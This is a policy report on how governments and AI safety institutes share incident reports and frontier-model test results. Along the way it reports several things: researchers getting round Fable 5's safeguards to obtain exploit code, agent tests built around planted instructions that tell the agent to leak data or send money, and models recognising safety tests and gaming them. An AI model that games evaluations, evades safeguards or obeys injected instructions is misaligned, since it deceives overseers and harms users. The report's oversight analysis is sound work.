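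A report could also reach a foreign government through the US federal government. Once California has sent it there, federal secrecy law governs any further sharing. Cal OES may allow developers to follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of California's, and that rule need not require them to tell California anything. According to the text on AGORA, only federal rules can qualify, so a report to the AI Office never replaces one to California.

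### Results that developers supplied by agreement

What UK AISI and CAISI may pass on depends largely on what they promised the developers whose models they test. If UK AISI breaks such a promise, it may not receive the developer's next model, whereas the AI Office can demand documents even from a company that no longer trusts it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without British pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. There is no sign that a breach of confidence was the reason, but the case shows how easily a developer can skip the tests.

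Britain has been adding partners for exchanges of this kind. Its memorandum with Australia, signed by May 2026, covers information on emerging capabilities and risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises a stronger focus on sharing information about frontier risks. Britain's memorandum with Singapore also includes information sharing, as the Singaporean ministry announced in *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance*. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions AI security. Such agreements give officials a contact and a reason to call, but they can't release either government from promises it has made to a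 developer.

If the developer consents, an institute can avoid the limits on sharing information with foreign governments by publishing its findings. UK AISI published its assessment of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the Commission would not say whether its own AI Office had access to the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Officials in Brussels could then read the British findings without a confidentiality arrangement.

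Governments sometimes obstruct exchanges that the law allows. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give UK AISI new models before release, but reversed its position in October, according to a *Telegraph* report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers had good reason to comply, even though it was only a request.

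### Which obstacles are legal bars

Information is legally protected as a **trade secret** only while it stays secret, so a leak can permanently destroy its value. The account of the developer's monitoring in the Lyon file is the obvious example, because a rival could copy the system and an attacker could learn how to avoid it. The authority must keep trade secrets confidential unless the developer consents to disclosure. The AI Act also makes an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

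**Classification.** Originator control can apply to a result as well as to the secret behind it. Suppose an American agency lends UK AISI a classified test of hacking ability, and a model's scores would reveal what the test contains. UK AISI would then need American permission before showing the scores to the Canadian government, which would need permission again before telling anyone else. Intelligence agencies reduce this problem with a "tear line", below which they write a version of the report that is safe to pass on. The law bars officials who receive classified information from disclosing it, but the government that classified it can choose to release it.

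**Personal data.** EU data-protection law applies to personal data that authorities handle under the AI Act (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Niestadt reports that the Commission has renewed until 27 December 2031 the decisions that let personal data flow freely to the UK. The Commission could therefore pass the names of the Lyon hospital's staff to London more easily than the developer's trade secrets. For a country without such a decision, it would need another legal basis or would have to remove the names.

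Removing internet addresses loses more useful information, since a hospital in Singapore might recognise the same agent by its address. Two authorities could instead scramble their addresses with the same secret key and compare the results. Without a key, a computer could quickly reverse the scrambling by trying all of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses of the older type (IPv4). The scrambled addresses may still count as personal data in law, but a leak would do much less harm.

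**Export control laws** can treat technical information like a physical product, so that emailing a file abroad requires a licence. The Lyon report might need one if the developer attached the agent's working attack code. About 40 countries coordinate their controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Since 2017, some of its rules on hacking tools have exempted information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. A similar exemption for a model's instructions on making a pathogen would be much harder to justify. A company may not export controlled information without a licence, but the government that controls the export can grant one.

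Competition law mainly constrains developers that share reports with one another. If one developer's report reveals that it will delay its next model by two months, rivals who read it could slow down or raise prices, and a competition authority might treat the exchange as collusion. Governments can share the report with one another without this problem if they keep it from other developers, and whoever runs a shared reporting desk can delete the commercial details.

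**Fear of liability** can stop people from sharing what the law allows them to share. A company's lawyers might commission a frank, privileged memo on how an AI agent escaped. Most US federal appeals courts hold that once a company gives such a memo to one government agency, the company can no longer withhold it from private plaintiffs. The lawyers will therefore want to share as little as possible with as few authorities as possible.

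| Obstacle | What it affects in the Lyon file | Bar or choice | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | How the monitoring works | Legal bar on the authority | The developer, by consenting; the Commission, through a confidentiality arrangement |
| Classification | The French note | Legal bar on recipients | France |
| Personal data | Names and addresses in the logs | Legal bar with exceptions | Whoever holds the logs, by removing or scrambling them |
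| Export controls | Attack code, if attached | Legal bar until licensed | The exporting government |
| Competition law | Nothing, unless developers see the file | Legal bar on companies | Whoever runs the exchange, by deleting commercial details |
| Fear of liability | Any frank internal analysis | Choice | Legislators, by protecting candid reports |
| Political pressure | Anything | Choice | The government applying it |

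None of the legal prohibitions seems to cover a short warning about the flaw in the login software. If officials in London never hear about the flaw, most likely someone in Brussels decided not to warn them or nobody had the job of doing so.

### Deciding what to share

Officials who are allowed to share information still have to decide whether they should. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a procedure for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the International Network. If sharing an item seems useful, they would ask whether it includes sensitive or proprietary information, and whether a leak could help others build more capable AI or endanger national security.

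| Answers | Decision | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No to both | Share by default | Testing software, evaluation standards, definitions of an incident |
| At least one unclear, neither yes | Decide case by case | Detailed evaluation methods, results on released models, risk forecasts |
| Yes to at least one | Withhold from the Network for now, but perhaps tell a trusted ally | Results on unreleased models, cyber incidents at developers, model weights |

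Two of these decisions apply to evaluation methods. The software that runs a test is safe to share, and UK AISI already gives away its Inspect platform. The test questions and the techniques for drawing out a dangerous ability need more care, because they might help a criminal draw out the same ability. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data, which makes its later scores meaningless. The framework handles evaluation methods well, although Thurnherr adds that institutes that share everything may all rely on the same flawed method.

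Deciding whether to share a dangerous-capability result is harder. If UK AISI found that an unreleased model could break into hospital networks, under the framework it would withhold the result from the Network, though it might tell an ally. After release, it would decide case by case whether to share the same result. But hospitals need the warning before release, when there is still time to prepare. The framework doesn't account for this because the benefits it includes are consensus, trust and capacity among the institutes, and the harm that a warning could prevent isn't counted separately.

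The distinction between released and unreleased models also fits poorly with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. UK AISI nevertheless publicly reported that the model had completed a 32-step simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web. Defenders can judge from that result how serious the threat is, while attackers learn very little about how to carry out the attack. Thurnherr recommends finer categories, and separating information by level of detail is probably the most useful first step.

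For an unpatched weakness, the answer to the second question is usually yes, so an authority following the framework would withhold it. This makes sense for a flaw in a developer's own systems that would let a thief copy a model's weights, because only the developer can repair it and every extra person who knows adds to the risk. The flaw in the Lyon report is different, because hospitals everywhere run the software. Security researchers normally tell the software's makers first, give them a deadline (often 90 days), and then publish. Governments could do the same while privately advising hospitals to switch off the affected feature. The framework would be better if it also included the question of who can fix the problem.

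### The case for secrecy

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient had a 2 percent chance of leaking a document (an invented figure), sharing it with one trusted ally would add a 2 percent risk, while sharing it with ten recipients would add about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A leaked test result can do harm even if it contains no instructions, since it may give malicious people an idea they hadn't considered. Thurnherr and colleagues, who generally favour closer ties between the AI Office and UK AISI, suggest a shared incident register but would have each body separately monitor highly sensitive cases, such as cyberattacks on AI companies.

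Wide sharing can also reduce the number of reports. In the earlier invented example, pooling every report raised the chance of catching a fault in its first month from 52 to 65 percent. Suppose developers dislike the shared system and file a third fewer reports. The single authority would then receive four reports in an ordinary month instead of six, and eight after the fault appeared instead of 12. If it raised the alarm at eight, its false-alarm rate would be about 5 percent and it would catch the fault 55 percent of the time, hardly better than the three separate authorities. If developers filed half as many reports, it would do worse than the three authorities.

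Nobody has measured how many reports developers would withhold if authorities shared them abroad. The risk of deterring reports matters most where reporting is voluntary, as it is for nearly all near misses and everything UK AISI and CAISI receive by agreement. It is a weaker argument against sharing reports that companies must file, though companies can still choose how much to explain in them. The case for secrecy doesn't justify withholding counts, definitions and short warnings, because both dangers are smaller for these than for complete files.

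### What companies promise to tell governments

A developer can avoid most of these obstacles by reporting directly to foreign governments. Neither Article 78 nor SB 53 stops the Californian company from sending its own account of the Lyon incident, including trade secrets, to the British or Singaporean government. So it matters what developers have promised to tell governments and whether they keep those promises.

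In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that the companies had kept their commitments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met their standard for sharing information with government, because they had agreements giving CAISI's predecessor access to their models. All 16 companies belonged to some forum for sharing information, but only seven belonged to one that demonstrably shared information about risks.

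The method probably scores the companies too low, because a firm that told officials something in confidence and never mentioned it publicly got no credit. The result is also dated, since Google and Microsoft, both among the 16, have since signed testing agreements with CAISI that would probably earn them the point. However, the evidence the researchers accepted concerned a single American institute, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that a company had told anyone in Europe or Asia.

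Developers' safety frameworks explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but are often too vague to settle the matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company that combined the best practices of all 12 would already score 54 percent.

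They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions. A company that promised to inform governments "as appropriate" could wait a month before telling anyone and still claim to have kept its word.

California's SB 53 gives clearer promises some force. It requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers how it responds to critical safety incidents, and to comply with it. If a company's framework said it would alert any affected foreign government within three days, California's attorney general could probably seek a penalty if the company failed to do so, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Companies therefore have a good reason to leave specific deadlines out of their frameworks.

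## What government AI institutes share, and who can test unreleased models

A government doesn't have to rely on a developer's promises if it can test the model itself or get results from another government that has. Nine countries and the EU exchange mostly testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As of 2026, few of them are known to have tested the most capable unreleased models.

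### What the International Network does

CAISI, then under a different name, founded the Network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and an invitation looks unlikely for now because NIST lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the American aims in the Network.

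The members called themselves the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when CAISI hosted them in San Diego. The new name came with a narrower task, "strengthening the science that underpins AI evaluation", according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Britain coordinates the Network in 2026. The narrower task probably makes it easier for members to keep cooperating, since the American administration, which dislikes AI regulation, and the European Commission, which enforces it, can still agree on how to measure a model's abilities.

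In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, most of them ordinary good laboratory practice. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe it well enough for others to repeat it, and state how uncertain the result is. Five questions stayed open:

- whether to base tests on a theory of how an ability could lead to real harm
- what to test first when money and staff are short
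- what to share and what to keep secret
- how flexible a report template should be
- how to test a whole AI product rather than the model inside it.

Individual members have since taken up some of these questions. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists a Singaporean post on testing whole products, a Canadian one on what to share and a French one on priorities. The French post recommends first working out which decision a result could change, and beginning with quick tests.

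The members also met in Seoul in 2026, around the time they finished their first guidance document, the International Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests that reuse existing questions and mark the answers automatically, often with a second model. It leaves out agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. The DseWiki and Hugging Face incidents both involved misbehaving agents, so the document would have helped little with either. The members started with automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run these first, and they plan to focus particularly on agents next.

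### Joint tests across languages and with agents

Members have also tested models together. One exercise examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, and each institute had people review the answers in its own languages, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). A model also graded the answers so that the institutes could compare its grades with the human reviews.

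The next exercise tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. For the first strand, the institutes assembled 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Most came from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including French and Telugu, and gave the agents simulated tools so that mistakes could not harm anyone.

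Some tasks were openly malicious, such as retrieving another person's chat history, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send private data or money to a third party. In the remaining tasks nobody was attacking, but a careless agent could do damage, for instance by posting a list of tweets without noticing that one contained a password.

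An agent that flatly refused a harmless task failed it. A low pass rate could therefore mean that a model was dangerous or that it was overcautious, and an official would need the breakdown of failures to tell which. Human reviewers gave the final verdicts, and the institutes counted how often the verdicts of two judge models differed from theirs.

The published report identifies the models only by letters. The two agents are Model A, which is "larger, closed-weights", and Model B, which is smaller with open weights. Seah and colleagues state that the exercise focused more on learning how to test agents than on the test results. That is reasonable for a young field, and anonymity probably makes it easier for institutes to work together. But a government that read about a serious weakness in Model A would not know which developer to contact or which products to avoid.

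The exercise's one general observation was that agents can struggle to handle sensitive data properly even when nobody is trying to trick them. Singapore and South Korea followed this up in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), using 12 routine tasks such as setting up a new employee. They agreed on the agent's software and the grading criteria, but each built its own test environment to see whether that changed the findings. This directly tests how comparable two institutes' results are, and other pairs could copy it.

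The United States does not appear among the participants in either of the Network's exercises, although it is a member and is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has worked separately with Britain on methods, and the Network's guidance cites a joint British and American paper on how to analyse test logs.

### No documented channel for urgent warnings

All of these outputs are mainly about testing methods, which help only governments that already have access to a model. A government without access would still need to be told if a particular model could break into hospital networks.

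The Network's two 2026 announcements and its guidance document do not mention a channel for urgent warnings. They contain no list of emergency contacts, no severity scale and no deadline for telling other members about a dangerous result. The closest proposal is in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry, ISED. It suggests that evaluators could securely send details of how they defeated a model's safeguards to trusted parties, such as the Network's members. It does not explain who would receive the details or what they would do next.

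Officials who have met in San Diego and Seoul may have an informal channel. They presumably have one another's phone numbers, and a call may well be faster than a formal notice. But this channel depends on particular people staying in their jobs, and CAISI had no permanent head in November.

### Why two institutes can disagree about the same model

Suppose that members did start exchanging results. A foreign official would first have to work out whether a difference between two scores meant anything.

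Some differences are chance. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The test contains only a sample of the questions that evaluators could have asked, so the score comes with a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent. The Wilson formula, a standard method for success rates, gives the same range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with p = 0.83, n = 100 and z = 1.96.

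Another model scores 87 percent, with an interval of 79 to 92 percent. If the two were equally good, a gap of four or more points would appear nearly half the time. Detecting a true difference between 83 and 87 percent with 80 percent reliability would require about 1,250 questions per model.

Other differences come from the way each institute ran the test:

- **Compute.** UK AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) on a simulated network attack. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was still improving at that limit. An institute that could afford only a tenth as much would have reported a weaker attacker.
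- **Model version.** A month later UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts, where the earlier version had managed three. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 37 percent of the time. But the newer version also completed a simulation called Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, so the improvement was probably real.
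- **Safeguards.** Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. An institute that tested only Fable 5 could mistake a blocked request for a lack of ability.
- **Prompts.** Evaluators who keep rewording their instructions until the score on a set of questions goes up will overstate the model's ability. The Network's guidance recommends adjusting prompts on 70 to 80 percent of the questions and reporting results only for the rest.
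- **Tools and hosting.** An agent that can run code will do better than one that can only answer in text. Companies that host a model may also run a compressed version or limit how much text it can take in.

Requiring every institute to use identical settings would not always be fair, because a prompt that suits one model may bring out little of what another can do. Under the Network's guidance, scoring should always be the same, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do.

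In its guidance, ISED asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. The official needs these details if, for example, two institutes give the same 100 hacking tasks to what they both call Model X.

| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What an ordinary user could do | The most the model can do |
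| Version | March | May |
| Safeguards | On | Off |
| Compute per task | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
| Score (95% interval) | 40% (31–50%) | 70% (60–78%) |

Chance is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap. An official who saw only the scores might conclude that one institute was incompetent, or take the average of 55 percent, which describes no real situation. With the full reports, the official can see that both results may be right. A's score is the better guide to the risk from ordinary users, while B's is the better guide to what could happen if a criminal got around the safeguards. But the official still can't tell from the reports how much of the gap comes from the newer version, the missing safeguards or the extra compute. To find out, the institutes would have to repeat the test, changing one setting at a time.

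### Who could test Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. The company briefed the American and British governments around the launch, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

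Britain has the clearest record of early access. UK AISI published its results for Mythos Preview in April, and The Decoder reported that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute had already acted on them. The model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. In a simulated 32-step network attack, which UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

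UK AISI cautioned that the result does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, the finding concerned the danger of a named model and came with practical advice for organisations that might be attacked. The institute published it independently of the Network.

It is less clear when the US government first tested Mythos Preview. On the day of the launch, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported "ongoing discussions" about giving officials access, and suggested that a legal battle might be complicating them. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons targeting or mass surveillance. CAISI may still have tested the model before the launch. Anthropic said in June that it had worked with American officials on pre-release testing for nearly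 two years, but it gave no date for this model.

The rest of Europe waited much longer. In April, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was talking to Anthropic but could not test the model. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its new model in the spring, while Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP, an association of privacy professionals). Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

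A few days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be allowed to join Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure (Agence Europe, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). On 10 September, five months after the launch of Mythos Preview, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing a successor, Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Anthropic had already moved on to Mythos 5.1 by then.

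AI capabilities can change substantially in five months. In February, UK AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

The Commission's legal powers played no visible part in ENISA's access to Mythos. In the spring, the Commission's spokesman had said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, Brussels would secure access if it needed it. When ENISA did get access, he credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, doubts that the AI Act clearly covers a model that its developer blocks in the EU, even if someone elsewhere uses it to hack European systems. ENISA is also separate from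 the AI Office, which can order changes, and the Commission did not say in its announcement whether the AI Office could test the model too.

Access for other countries grew mainly through Project Glasswing. On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Most run critical infrastructure or supply software to those who do, and they use the model to look for flaws in their own code. This makes them safer, but their governments do not learn from it how dangerous the model would be if misused. It is unclear whether the Network's smaller institutes, such as Kenya's, have tested any of these models.

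| Model | US government | UK AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Discussing access at launch; date of first test unclear | Published results in April and May | No confirmed access that spring |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before release | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before release | ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Anthropic supplied "a set of U.S. organizations" | No access before release | Unclear |

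### How Washington came to go first

The US government may not have learned about Mythos Preview before Britain did. It gained a head start over the following months, as it began to use its power over American companies.

The first step was the presidential order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It sets out a voluntary scheme that gives the federal government access to models up to 30 days before "trusted partners", which officials help to choose. The order does not mention foreign governments. If UK AISI counted as a trusted partner, it could start testing up to a month after the Americans; otherwise, it might have to wait longer. The law firm DWT (2026) expects the American assessments to build on CAISI's existing work. The scheme also includes nondisclosure terms, which could limit what American officials tell their allies.

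The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences for new models. Ten days later, the government used a different power to end everyone's access to two models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationalities. An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

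The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the same code. If that is right, the researchers had found a gap in the safeguards but no new danger. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but others who have the Amazon report can easily check its claim.

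The dispute was partly about how to judge the seriousness of such a bypass. Developers and governments had no agreed scale, so the same report could look like an emergency to officials and a minor matter to the company. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. A scale like this would also help a foreign government that received a warning about a bypass.

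Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the company says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. At first, Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations, while the company and the government discussed its other partners.

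Foreign governments had little part in this. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so it was well placed to judge whether the Amazon report was alarming. But the directive barred foreign nationals and Anthropic had suspended all users, which presumably left the British testers without access while American officials decided what to do. When the models returned, Anthropic promised the US government wider early access, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and its misuse reports before publication. It made no such promises to other governments in the same announcement, though it said it hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination.

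In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could use new frontier models, a choice developers had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). A White House official replied that it does not approve releases. Both statements may be accurate, since a company that has just had two models shut down has good reason to follow informal advice.

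By September the policy had affected Britain. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time when it released Mythos 5.1. Two weeks later, Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had requested that new models be withheld until the US government had tested them. A senior official gave the reason as "because they're American companies" and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

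The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. This makes sense for the US government, because officials can use a model that finds flaws in federal networks to fix them first. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and the longer UK AISI waits for access, the longer they may not know what to prepare for. Even after the reversal that The Straits Times reported in October, developers have no obligation to give Britain early access, and the US government could change its policy again.

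### A few strong institutes or many weak ones

One reply is that most countries don't need to test frontier models themselves, because a few strong institutes could do it better as long as they shared their findings.

There is a good case for concentrating the work. UK AISI has been developing hacking tests since 2023, and ten attempts at a single simulated attack can use up to a billion tokens. An institute with a handful of staff could not do this and would probably run the same public tests as everyone else. Every extra institute with access also raises the risk of a leak, which is presumably why ENISA had to spend so long agreeing on security.

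Suppose, for illustration, that a strong institute finds 80 percent of a model's dangerous abilities and a weak one finds 20 percent. Five weak institutes that worked independently and shared everything would together find 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵), or fewer if their tests overlapped. A government with a weak institute would learn more from the strong one than from its own if the strong one shared over a quarter of its findings (0.2/0.8).

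How much the strong institutes share therefore matters a great deal, and their record is mixed. UK AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within weeks of the launch, when they were still useful to officials in Brussels and Berlin. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November. From then on, governments outside the United States could benefit from CAISI's work only when American officials chose to share it privately.

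The September request also showed that a single decision in Washington could cut off the world's best-funded institute from new models. More institutes would not have solved this, since the White House could have kept the models from Canada or Kenya just as easily. A legal right to test would help more. The AI Office has this right for models on the European market, but it lacks the specialists to use it fully.

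Smaller institutes can still contribute things that UK AISI cannot easily supply, as the joint exercises showed. Kenya wrote fraud tasks, and native speakers checked whether apparent refusals in Telugu or Kiswahili were real. Smaller institutes could do the same for frontier models if the institutes with access sent them the models' answers to review. They would then also see some of the evidence themselves, without waiting for the UK or US to decide what to publish.

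## The United States and China: watching a rival and opening a channel

China isn't a member of the International Network, so American officials learn about Chinese models mostly by testing what Chinese companies release. Several of the best Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and test them without asking their developers.

### What American testers learn from Chinese releases

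The most recent published assessment covers Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that had suggested old wikis to the researchers who found DseWiki. UK AISI and CAISI released it on 23 July 2026 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), six days after Moonshot promoted the model at a Shanghai conference. They used a small set of public and private tests, including ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3's overall score was 32.2 percent, while the top American models, which the institutes didn't name, averaged 76.2 percent.

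NIST explains that the institutes ran the closed American models with their safeguards switched off, which makes sense in a comparison of raw ability. But testers normally need a developer's help to switch off safeguards, and Moonshot isn't known to have helped with K3. Its engineers might have got a somewhat higher score from the model, though probably not 44 points higher.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April, using nine benchmarks in five areas. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, with its best results in mathematics, software engineering and natural science. V4 Pro scored about 200 points above Moonshot's older Kimi K2.5. The eight-month lag is the gap between V4 Pro's release in April 2026 and the August 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-5,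 an American model of similar ability (Digital Today, a South Korean outlet).

DeepSeek's own estimate is the closest thing to a Chinese counter-evaluation. Its technical paper puts V4 three to six months behind the frontier and compares it with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. So DeepSeek and CAISI disagree mainly about which American model V4 matches. A developer can prepare its model for public tests, which may inflate the scores, while CAISI may get weaker performance from an unfamiliar model than its developer does.

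The lag suggests how long governments have before a dangerous ability reaches a model that anyone can download. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of eight months would put a Chinese equivalent in December. But an overall lag is a poor guide to any single ability, and K3 was still far behind on hacking in July.

Chinese critics have mostly attacked the motives behind American assessments. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) carries a translated report by CNAS, a Washington think tank, which wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The Chinese introduction calls the report a product of confrontational thinking and argues that its talk of security threats is ultimately lobbying to hold China back. That may fairly describe some readers in Washington, but it doesn't challenge the report's figures, such as DeepSeek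 R1's score of 38.6 percent on a test of virology skills, against a human average of 22.6 percent. A Chinese laboratory could rerun the test on the same weights, and a different score would be a much stronger reply than criticism of the report's motives.

CAISI has also made its work easier to dismiss. Its earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking combined ordinary science and mathematics tests with a "CCP alignment score", which measures how closely a model's answers match Chinese Communist Party talking points. NIST gave K2 Thinking a score of about 26 percent. An American agency choosing a chatbot may well want to know this, but a Chinese official who sees the score next to the safety results will probably trust those results less.

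### What a download can't show

A model may behave differently once it recognises a test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. In one test, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro described the scenario as probably fictional. This awareness mainly undermines tests of how a model tends to behave, and affects tests of ability less unless the model deliberately performs badly.

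The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned on 20 November that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Even a large test can miss rare failures. If a tester tries 10,000 prompts and sees no dangerous response, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03 percent (3/10,000, the 95 percent upper limit). For a hypothetical model receiving ten million requests a day, that rate would mean 3,000 dangerous responses daily. A deliberately hidden trigger phrase is even harder to find, because a tester who doesn't know it may never type it.

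The weights also reveal nothing about the models a company keeps for itself, and little about its training runs or near misses during them. Satellite images can help analysts estimate a data centre's power use, but they can't show what the chips are computing. No foreign government is known to have detected either of the OpenAI incidents before outsiders made them public.

Chinese testers have a harder job because the strongest American models are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in China. The House committee found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative. So a Chinese institute can download weaker American models, but to test the best ones it needs a foreign partner or an account that breaks the developer's terms.

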